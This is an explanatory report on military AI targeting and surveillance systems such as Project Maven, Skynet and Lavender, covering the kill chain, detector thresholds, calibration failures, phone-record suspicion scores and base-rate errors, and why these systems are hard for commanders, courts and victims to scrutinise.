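# Why algorithmic targeting and surveillance systems resist human oversight and legal scrutiny

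## What the systems do and what "black box" means

Algorithmic targeting systems are programs that help armed forces and intelligence agencies decide whom and what to attack. They search more drone video, satellite images and communications records than any staff of analysts could, and produce a list of people, vehicles or buildings for a human to consider. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have all used such software in recent wars. The officer who approves a strike, the investigator who later examines it and the families of those killed often cannot learn why the target was proposed, or whether software proposed it.

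People call such a system a black box, meaning that they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. The term covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### What goes in and what comes out

The systems mostly use drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and messages, and records of where phones have been. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of what outsiders know about these tools, also lists infrared sensors, biometric data and social media posts in which Russian soldiers complain about their supplies.

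Three kinds of output matter for targeting. The simplest is a detected object. The software draws a box round part of an image and labels it "truck" or "building", usually with a confidence score, which may not equal the probability that the label is right. The second is a score for a person, based on their calls, contacts and movements. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly scored mobile phone users in Pakistan to pick out possible couriers for terrorist groups. The third is a recommended target, a specific person or place that the software proposes attacking, sometimes with a suggested weapon.

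Some of these outputs are harder to check than others. An analyst who doubts a box marked "truck" can look at the picture. The analyst can't check a suspicion score this way, because it summarizes thousands of records that no one has read. A recommendation may itself be based on boxes and scores.

### The kill chain

Militaries use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. It missed Saddam Hussein, whom American soldiers captured eight months later. Even a very fast kill chain can miss its target, which matters when speed is the argument for more software.

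The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They apply mainly to targets that turn up during an operation and were not in the day's plan. Planned targets go through a slower cycle, with detailed planning about 72 hours ahead. Under the US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), crews and staff use the same six steps at the end of that cycle to confirm the planners' decisions.

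In the find step, a sensor picks up something that might be a target. Staff may nominate it for a closer look, keep watching it, discard it, or add it to the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack. Software is best suited to this step. Detectors scan video for vehicles and buildings, and scoring programs search phone records for people.

The fix step establishes what a potential target is and exactly where it is. This provides "positive identification", which the US Air Force calls crucial to having a valid target. Software now merges the feeds during this step, so a phone location and a drone image can appear as one symbol on a map.

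Tracking keeps sensors on the target. If the sensors lose it, staff return to the fix step, or possibly to the beginning of the process. Image recognition can follow a vehicle from frame to frame. Analysts can also search recorded data to see where the vehicle came from, so one detection may lead to further candidates for attack.

Only in the fourth step, confusingly also named "target", do staff check the candidate against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the damage to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Software can display the protected sites, suggest the weapon and help with the estimate. The law that staff apply here comes down to three rules:

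- Distinction: attackers may aim only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

In the engage step, forces send the order and strike. In Ukraine, a scout can enter coordinates in an Android app, Kropyva, which passes them automatically to the nearest artillery battery. In the assess step, staff examine the result and can again use image recognition, on pictures taken after the strike. In the first assessment under the US Department of Defense's procedure, staff confirm that the weapon hit the target and estimate the damage. A strike could pass this assessment even if the building it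 hit had been wrongly identified.

The legal check comes fourth, after three steps in which software does much of the sorting. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. So by the time a lawyer or commander first sees a candidate target, other people and programs have usually decided what it is supposed to be. Haste makes this worse, and the US Air Force warns that a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because it leaves too little time for detailed coordination.

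### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, while a human formally makes the decision. Nearly all the systems in the following sections are decision-support systems.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts that militaries have used decision-support systems since the 1970s, at first as intricate decision trees. A traditional program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed using a fixed formula. It gives the same answer every time, and a sceptical officer can check the calculation on paper. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, so an officer cannot check their output in the same way.

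Decision support is closer to autonomous weapons than the term suggests. The same object detector could feed a map on a commander's screen or guide a munition, and only the person in between makes the first arrangement "support". Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust that word because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in practice the human may simply approve what the software recommends. They also criticise diplomats and scholars for concentrating on autonomous weapons and neglecting decision support, which may matter more. When an autonomous weapon strikes, software has plainly selected the target, but with decision support the official answer is always that a human did, and the account can omit the software's role entirely.

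### From unwatched video to the war with Iran

The American programme began with more drone video than analysts could watch. Allen (2017) described a team of analysts who worked around the clock but got through only a fraction of one drone's data, and nobody looked at most of the rest. They counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into PowerPoint or Excel.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the team a deliberately narrow first task, to detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. He also gave it a steering group that included the department's lawyers. According to Allen, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start where lives were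 not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the first algorithms reached analysts in early December.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, an account of a talk he gave in 2017, also reports his promise that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Allen already saw that the difficulty would come when the same footage used for a fairly harmless task, such as counting cars, was used to show that a particular man was taking a direct part in hostilities. That finding would make him open to attack.

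Google supplied some of Maven's early technology under a contract signed in September 2017. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees petitioned the chief executive over the contract, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that nearly a dozen resigned, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number at "dozens". On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Maven lost a supplier because of the protest, but the programme continued, with Palantir, Amazon, Anduril and Microsoft reportedly working on it.

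Maven also grew well beyond counting. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many data feeds, including Maven's detections, on one screen, where yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that its forces had relied on Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She stressed that humans checked the recommendations and that the software did not decide whether to strike.

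The evidence from other wars is patchier. Palantir's chief executive has claimed that its software is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but the company sells the software and the claim is hard to test. Some of Ukraine's best-known targeting tools may contain no AI. Experts have described one, the artillery system GIS Arta, as "traditional software". Israeli military representatives called the fighting in Gaza in May 2021 the first AI war. Journalists reported much heavier use of AI there after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, including the Gospel, which recommends targets such as buildings, and Lavender, which rates individuals.

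Every US combatant command was using the Maven Smart System by the 2026 war with Iran, according to Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the project, in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She said the system now combined image recognition with large language models (which process and generate text), including Anthropic's Claude. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 12,000 by early April. Manson cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason for those numbers, although Central Command credits AI with cutting some processes from days or hours to seconds. AI's role in individual strikes is also uncertain, including in the one that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that it is difficult to identify the precise role of such a system in any particular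 use of force without privileged access.

### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. Its examples are civilian, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, but the distinctions also apply to targeting.

The most familiar kind of black box is a system kept secret deliberately. A state classifies it, or a company protects it as a trade secret. Someone knows how the system works, so an order to disclose would reveal it.

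A person who lacks technical knowledge may not understand a system even with every document about it. A judge who receives a model's source code and test results, for example, may understand the model no better. Training and independent experts both help.

The third form comes from machine learning itself, at the scale that makes it useful. To build a system that recognises a truck from 5,000 metres, programmers give a neural network a great many labelled images rather than a written description of a truck, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. What the network has learned is spread across those numbers, and no single one of them represents "truck". Cukor once described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware. A competent programmer could read those lines in an afternoon and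 still have no idea why the trained network flagged a particular roof. Neither disclosure nor expertise solves this problem, because even the developers cannot trace how the network reached its answer. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that many existing systems may never be capable of transparency.

Human judgement is also opaque. An analyst who thinks a man looks like a fighter may not know exactly why. But an investigator can question the analyst and ask colleagues whether they agreed. Their answers may be rationalisations, but the investigator can check them against the footage.

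Targeting adds two sources of opacity that do not depend on neural networks. One is the loss of provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and who changed it. When one program passes its output to another, it may not pass on that record. A map symbol marked "command post" looks the same whether it is based on this morning's drone pass or on a database entry that nobody has checked for years.

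The other is missing records. To reconstruct a decision by even the simplest program, an investigator needs an audit trail, which is a stored record of the inputs, the model version, the output and what the human did with it. This is the most ordinary of the five sources and in one respect the worst, because a court can order the release of a secret file but not of a log that nobody kept.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses "double black box" to describe AI that its own users cannot understand, used within a national security process that classification hides from outsiders. In *The Double Black Box*, a short Just Security piece on the thesis of her 2025 book (reviewed in Patel 2025), she argues that overseers will find it harder to check the executive and that the officials who make the decisions cannot fully understand how they are made.

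Calling a system a "black box" therefore seldom explains, by itself, why a check failed. A commander with full clearance may be unable to understand how the model produced its output, while a survivor who asks for the reason behind a strike will usually be stopped by secrecy before the model's workings become an issue. An inspector with clearance and help from engineers could still find that there is no log. For each kind of check, we have to ask which source of opacity blocks it and whether anyone could have removed that obstacle.

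## How image-recognition software finds objects in drone and satellite imagery

An object detector is a program that draws labelled boxes on a picture. An analyst who doubts a box can check the picture itself, so a detector's mistakes are easier to catch than those of most other targeting software. In practice, this safeguard depends on how many boxes the analyst has to review, how sharp and recent the picture is, and a setting called the threshold, which the analyst may know nothing about.

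### From labelled pictures to a box

People first draw boxes on images by hand and pick a class for each box from a fixed list. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven. The work is tedious and hard to do consistently. Manson told The Wire China that Maven began with volunteers from the armed services, some of whom got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Maven then tried several companies, with varying success. Labelling is still a problem, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

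Developers use the labelled images to train a neural network. The network receives each image as a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same. The network's millions of weights start close to random, so its first boxes are nonsense. A training program measures how far the network's boxes and classes are from the labellers', calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. After many passes through the images, the boxes mostly match the labels, and the developers freeze the weights.

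When a drone sends a new frame, the network does the same arithmetic with the frozen weights. It typically produces thousands of candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. The software removes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one, then any that score below the threshold. The analyst sees the remaining boxes, each with a label and score such as "truck, 0.87".

None of these steps produces a reason that a person could check. An engineer could repeat the calculation and get 0.87 again without learning why the software classified the object as a truck. The labellers only drew boxes and gave no reasons either. The closest thing to a reason is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affected the score.

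A box also leaves out most of what an analyst would notice in the scene. Suppose a truck is parked outside a bakery, with people queuing beside it. The detector may correctly report one truck and eleven people, but it will not report a bread queue unless someone has made bread queues a class and labelled enough examples. Maven's detectors had a similar problem in Ukraine. Manson said they couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike.

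The early versions also assessed each video frame separately, and in Somalia the boxes flickered on and off so distractingly that analysts soon stopped using them, Manson told Hendrix. The team also had to choose between a box and a blob as the marker. A blob could hide whatever a person was carrying on one shoulder, which might be a weapon or a child.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are rocket launchers. The same detector, run on the same images, gives very different lists of suspected launchers at two different confidence thresholds.

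| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other vehicles flagged (false positives) | 50 | 5 |
| Precision: share of flagged vehicles that are launchers | 9 of 59, or 15% | 6 of 11, or 55% |
| Recall: share of launchers that the detector finds | 90% | 60% |

With a lower threshold, the software finds three more launchers but also flags 45 more harmless vehicles. An army under rocket fire might accept this, particularly if it has enough analysts to look at all 59 flagged vehicles, but a commander about to bomb the edge of a town might not. Whoever sets the threshold is making a targeting decision, because it determines how many wrongly flagged vehicles to accept for each extra launcher. It may not look like one, since an engineer may have typed the number into a settings file months before.

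The person who reviews the list may never see the detector's threshold. A yellow box looks the same whether one in seven of the flags on the list is right or more than half are. The launchers that the detector missed don't appear at all. The missing threshold is among the easiest obstacles to understanding a detector to remove, since the developers know the number and could display it.

An accuracy figure can hide a program's failure to find launchers. The low setting classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly and the high setting 991. A program that never flagged anything would find no launchers, but it would classify 990 vehicles correctly, more than the low setting.

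Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If the army moves the low-threshold detector to a district with 1,000 vehicles and only one launcher, it will still flag about 50 harmless vehicles, and at best one flag in 51 will be right. Test results from a battlefield with many launchers are therefore a poor guide to the detector's precision in a town with few.

An analyst can read the confidence score as the probability that a box is correct only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that the share of correct boxes at each score equals that score. For example, nine in ten of the boxes marked 0.9 would be correct. The score is the output of the detector's last layer, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it is calibrated. Developers can measure the mismatch on images where they know the answers and rescale the scores to correct it, but the correction is only reliable for similar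 images.

### Changes of terrain, weather and sensor

A 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental targeting program shows how badly calibration can fail. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) also covered it that December. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 per cent.

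If most of its scores were near 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would have removed almost none of the errors. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on detection. He gave no sample size and did not define "accurate", so the two percentages are better treated as a warning than as a measurement. In March 2026 Military Times overstated the result by describing the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", when Simpson had described a test with a change of sensor and angle.

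Training an image-recognition network preserves any pattern that helps to separate one label from another, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the object. If nearly all the people in the training images walk across dusty yellow ground, the network learns to use the yellow ground to find people. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle. In Ukraine, the detectors failed in snow. At sea, a splash on the lens can make a drone boat with only one camera lose track of a ship.

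The obvious solution is more varied data, but armed forces find it hard to get. A car company can photograph as many pedestrians as it likes, from any angle, but armed forces can't do the same with Russian and Chinese missile launchers. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. Sometimes the military has thrown the data away. When Maven's staff wanted to build a detector for submarines, they discovered that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission.

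Retraining works. In Ukraine, the Americans collected images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, vendors retrained their algorithms on them, and the detection scores recovered. But this took time, and a war is busiest in its first days, when the detectors have been trained on the fewest images of it.

### How accurate Maven has been

The best-known figures for Maven cover one task, identifying a tank in various kinds of imagery. Soldiers identified it correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, dropping to 30 per cent in snow. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, April 2024) relays these figures from Bloomberg. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) gives a figure below 30 per cent, but for desert like that of western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape.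 This is puzzling because Manson describes desert as a setting where the algorithms had become good enough before they failed elsewhere.

More recent accounts give figures for particular places but no new overall rate. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent in Ukraine before the retraining. *Point, click, destroy* adds that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. Manson said that accuracy on Chinese ships, which the Americans began photographing in quantity in 2023, was still "not where anyone would want it to be", although the software could recognise a destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

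These percentages are hard to interpret because public accounts rarely distinguish between precision and recall. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, put the accuracy of Maven's first deployments at about 80 per cent after a week of combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says that more than half of the detections were wrong in Somalia, where the software arrived at the end of 2017. The two figures may describe different models or places, but both could also be true of the same detector. A detector that finds 80 per cent of the vehicles in a scene can still be wrong about most of the boxes it draws, as the launcher example shows.

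The comparison with soldiers needs the same caution. Manson said that the Maven team had no baseline for human performance and found it hard to establish whether the algorithms were better or worse than people. The 84 per cent figure is at least an attempt at a baseline, but it covers only one kind of object and doesn't account for speed or for the different mistakes that people and detectors make. In Somalia in 2017, the software labelled clouds as flying school buses, a mistake analysts would not make themselves and could correct at a glance. If the software mistook a lorry under a tarpaulin for a launcher of the same shape, analysts would find the error harder to catch because they might make it too.

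### Satellite images

Maven's developers began training models on satellite photographs in 2020. Satellites are less likely than drones to be shot down or jammed, as Kraus notes, but their pictures usually give an analyst less information.

Resolution is the first limit on what the software can identify. In good commercial satellite imagery, each pixel covers a square of ground about 30 centimetres across. A car takes up roughly 6 pixels by 15, and a standing person, seen from above, only two or three pixels in total. An analyst can count vehicles in such an image and often tell a lorry from a car, but can't see whether someone is holding a rifle. The software works from the same pixels, so even a label it assigns with high confidence can't supply detail the sensor didn't record.

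Satellites also leave gaps between one picture and the next. Oxford (2026), in *Vantor adds Google Earth AI models to Tensorglobe for secure mission support*, reports that Vantor, a satellite company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, claims its satellites can revisit a place up to 15 times a day. Even if those visits were evenly spaced, more than an hour and a half would pass between them, and ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Expands TensorGlobe With Google Earth AI Integration* limits the claim of several visits a day to "certain locations". Ordinary cameras also need daylight and a clear sky. Government spy satellites are few and expensive. Poulson, in *The next year of AI target analysis*, quotes an Anthropic product manager who hoped to move from seeing a tank "three times a year" with such satellites to following it continuously from the factory to the field. Without continuous coverage, a detector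 can find a truck in the same yard on Tuesday and Thursday but cannot establish that it is the same truck.

Change detection software compares two images of one place taken at different times and flags what is different, such as a new building or freshly dug earth. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has hired Vantor to do this. Shadows, crops and snow change as well, so someone has to pick out the changes that matter. The software may also miss a change in a building's use. If a headquarters moves out and a clinic moves in, the roof may look the same in both images. Sometimes there is a visible clue. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a wall that appeared between 2013 and 2016, separating the school in Minab from the naval base next to it.

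Every satellite image is also out of date by the time anyone acts on it. The agency's 2025 contract with Maxar for automatic detection of aircraft, ships and vehicles requires results within hours of collection, according to Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in a 2021 exercise, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI on satellite images to make a decision in one hour that might otherwise have taken five. An hour's delay hardly matters for a bridge, but a truck could be 50 kilometres away by then. The confidence score applies only to what the image shows, so it can still be 0.95 for a truck that left yesterday.

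### The view of threat in the labels

Anthony Downey, of Birmingham City University, thinks these systems have a more basic problem than their error rates. In *The alibi of AI* (2025), he asks how a political ideology based on "the paranoid projection of threat" comes to be hardwired into a machine. Part of his answer is labelling. The training images come from war zones where armed forces were already looking for enemies, and people working for those forces choose the labels. The detector then applies their idea of a threat to all later footage, and its output looks objective because it is a number.

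Downey is also concerned about the threshold. He argues that people who do intervene in these systems tend to expand the category of targets when they should be questioning it. This provides an alibi for widespread killing, because a calculation seems to have picked the targets.

Some of this follows from how detectors work. A detector can report only the classes on its list, so if the list includes launchers but not bread vans, it may well label a bread van as a launcher. Lowering the detection threshold also produces more targets, even when nothing on the ground has changed. But Downey draws his evidence mainly from journalists' reports about two systems used in Gaza: the Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender, which rates people. These reports do not show that an image detector was biased towards threat. Maven's known errors don't all lean that way either, since they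 include failing to recognise a tank in the snow.

Downey also quotes two scholars, Goldfarb and Lindsay, who take the opposite view that AI makes people more important in war, since somebody still has to judge what the system should maximise or minimise. Both sides accept that a person sets the threshold, but they differ over how much restraint to expect from that person.

The armed forces defend detectors as tools that just direct human attention. Central Command's chief technology officer, quoted by Airwars, said that its forces used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Maven's developers similarly told Manson that a contest between humans and their algorithms missed the point, because the algorithms could search more territory than any human and pick out things for a human to verify. Vantor describes one of its search tools as a coarse filter to use before better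 models or human review.

If an analyst really examines every box, the 50 false positives in the launcher example waste only time. Detectors can also detect civilians. *Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but Maven detected him in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video.

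The defence is weaker for objects the detector misses. An analyst who looks only where there are boxes will overlook some tanks and some shepherds that they might have found by searching the whole image. No one has shown that the lives saved outnumber those lost. One member of the Maven team claimed that ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project, but this claim is impossible to test. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after the software was introduced. The rise may have had other causes, and the US military keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted.

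Directing attention can also be dangerous. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The helicopter attack that followed killed two men who, according to the survivor, were farm labourers on their way home.

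## How phone and movement records become a suspicion score for a person

Mobile phone companies record which mast a phone connects to, when it connects and which numbers it calls. With enough of these records, an intelligence agency can reconstruct a person's pattern of life: where they sleep, how often they travel and whom they talk to. The records don't show whether the person belongs to an armed group, so agencies estimate this with software that compares everyone's pattern of life with those of a few known members and gives each person a score.

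Most of what outsiders know about this software comes from leaked American slides about Skynet and from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously about Lavender.

### Turning phone records into numbers

A typical record shows that a certain SIM card, in a certain handset, received a 40-second call through a certain mast at 9:14 on a Sunday. One person may produce thousands of these records in a month. The software reduces them to features, numbers that describe behaviour. One feature might be how many different masts the phone connected to that month, and another might be how many handsets the SIM card has been in.

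The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), lists the behaviour the agency looked for in Pakistani call records. This included using a phone only to receive calls, swapping SIM cards or handsets "excessively", and switching the phone off often. The agency also looked for overnight trips, permanent moves, airport visits, travelling companions, and contacts in common with suspects. Analysts wanted to know who travelled to or from Peshawar every other Sunday, and whom travellers called when they arrived in another city.

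The list makes some sense, because a courier who carries messages between leaders in hiding has to travel and may change phones to avoid surveillance. But every item on it also has innocent explanations.

| Behaviour | Why a militant might do it | Why someone else might |
|---|---|---|
| Changing phones | To avoid surveillance | They lost a phone while fleeing, or borrowed a relative's |
| Switching off often | To hide their location | They have no electricity to charge the phone |
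| Only receiving calls | To reveal fewer contacts | They can't afford to make calls |
| Moving home | To hide | A bomb destroyed the house, or an army told them to leave |
| Travelling regularly between two cities | To carry messages | They drive a lorry or report the news |
| Talking to a suspect | To plan an attack | They are the suspect's cousin, doctor or landlord |

War gives people more innocent reasons to change phones or addresses. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Israel had also cut the power lines, so people struggled to charge their phones. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists repeated changes of phone or address as possible grounds for suspicion (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch could not establish whether Lavender uses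 these features. If it does, the army's evacuation orders raised the scores of people who obeyed them.

Combining many features helps narrow the list of suspects, because few people have all of them. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the +972 investigation as saying that a person with several incriminating features gets a high rating. But the features are not independent evidence. Within a week, a family that flees a bombed house may lose its phones, change address, run out of power and end up in a crowded shelter beside a suspect. A model trained on peacetime records could count these as four separate reasons for suspicion, even though the bombing caused all of them.

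### Training on a few known members

A classifier is a program that sorts people into groups. Developers normally train one on examples of both members and non-members, but an intelligence agency has only a list of people it believes to be members, and no list of people who certainly aren't.

Human Rights Watch thinks that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, gets round this with "positive unlabeled learning". The developers train the classifier on the known members and on a much larger group of unlabelled people, an unknown number of whom are also members. The classifier learns which features distinguish the known members from this larger group, then searches the population for more people with those features.

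What the classifier can estimate directly is the chance that someone with a given set of features is on the agency's list. To convert that into the chance that they are a member, the developers have to divide it by the share of all members whom the agency already knows:

chance of being a member = chance of being on the list ÷ share of members on the list

Suppose the first number is 8 per cent for some man in Gaza. His chance of being a member is 40 per cent if the agency knows one member in five, but 16 per cent if it knows half of them. The agency can't calculate what share of members it knows without knowing how many it has missed, which is what it built the classifier to find out.

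The formula also assumes that the known members are a random sample of all members, and they almost certainly aren't. An agency that finds people by intercepting calls will mostly know the members who are careless with their phones. Its classifier will find more people who resemble them and miss a commander who never carries a phone.

Scoring people with a classifier can work well, as in medicine, where doctors can test the patients it picks out. Whether it works in targeting depends on how thoroughly someone checks the people it flags. Human Rights Watch calls the process largely "unsubstantiated guesswork", which is too harsh on the method in general.

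### Skynet

Another set of slides, dated June 2012 and published by The Intercept on the same day in May 2015, shows how the NSA tested this approach. The agency had the phones of seven known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership and wanted to find people who behaved similarly among the users of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. It described each phone with 80 features.

The NSA first averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by how closely its features matched that average. This worked badly, because a threshold that found half of the couriers also falsely flagged 20 per cent of other phones.

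It did much better with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the phone connected to more than 30 masts, and ends in a vote for or against "courier". Training picks the tests and varies them from tree to tree, and the share of trees that vote "courier" can serve as the score. An engineer can follow any one tree by hand, but a list of several hundred votes does little to explain to an analyst why a phone scored highly.

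To test the forest, the NSA trained it on six of the seven couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, then checked whether it would find the courier left out. The agency repeated this for each courier. Later it added phones to the training data from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", but kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The third column below shows how many false alarms each rate would produce across all 55 million phones.

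| Method | False alarm rate when finding half the couriers | False alarms among 55 million phones | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 on average |
| Average of known couriers | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

A false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent can still produce far more false alarms than correct matches. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but if there were 100, the model would find 50 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 other phones. About one flagged phone in 90 would belong to a courier.

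The rates are also uncertain because they rest on so few cases. In a test on 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is eight phones, and half of seven couriers is three or four people. The slides also report how high the couriers ranked, using an average in which first place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. The random forest averaged about 1/10. If that average covers the seven couriers, one in second place and another in fifth would be enough to produce it, even if the other five ranked too low to add much. With the extra training phones, the average fell to 1/14.

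Patrick Ball, a data scientist and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, he thought a flaw in the training made the results unsound. The agency did test each courier on a model trained without that courier's data. It also counted the owner of every randomly chosen phone as innocent, so any undiscovered couriers among them would have made its false alarm rate look slightly worse than it was. But it had only seven couriers, and neither point makes up for that.

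The NSA was encouraged that 21 of the 500 top-scoring phones were already under surveillance, since random guessing would have found fewer than one. This shows that the model's results overlapped with the choices of the agency's analysts. The analysts may have chosen those phones because of the same travel patterns, in which case the model's scores could have reproduced their mistakes.

One slide identifies the highest-scoring person among those who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore as "probably" Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief for many years. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan, who later sued the US government, has "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*.

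A reporter who covers militants has to travel to meet them, so his phone records may well look like a courier's. In that sense the model worked as the NSA intended. The slide also lists an ID number for Zaidan from the government's database of suspected terrorists, so he was already on file when the slide was written. An analyst who saw both the file and the score might have treated them as separate pieces of evidence against him, although both could have come from the same contacts and journeys.

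### Whether the scores led to strikes

Privacy International's headline claims more than the slides show, since they don't mention any strikes. The slides call the results preliminary, and the other set includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and decides which to pursue. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, questioned whether the agency used Skynet for targeting. Just Security considers it unlikely that the program selected targets alone, and more likely that people used such analysis as one of several sources.

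The concern was still reasonable, because the United States did kill people in Pakistan based on their behaviour. In a signature strike, the attacker doesn't know its targets' names, but attacks because their behaviour, such as gathering at a suspected training camp, matches a pattern it associates with militants. Skynet searched phone records for such a pattern. No public evidence connects a particular signature strike to a Skynet score, though secrecy would probably hide any connection.

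Just Security also warns that if officers rely on phone records for long enough, knowing certain people could come to count as taking a direct part in hostilities. Direct participation depends on a civilian's actions, but the records are better at showing whom the civilian knows.

### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

Suppose an agency scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are members of an armed group. Its model correctly flags 90 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

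| | Members | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 18,900 people flagged, 9,000 (48 per cent) are members, so a person on the list is slightly more likely not to be a member than to be one. The model wrongly flags only a small share of non-members, but non-members outnumber members 99 to 1.

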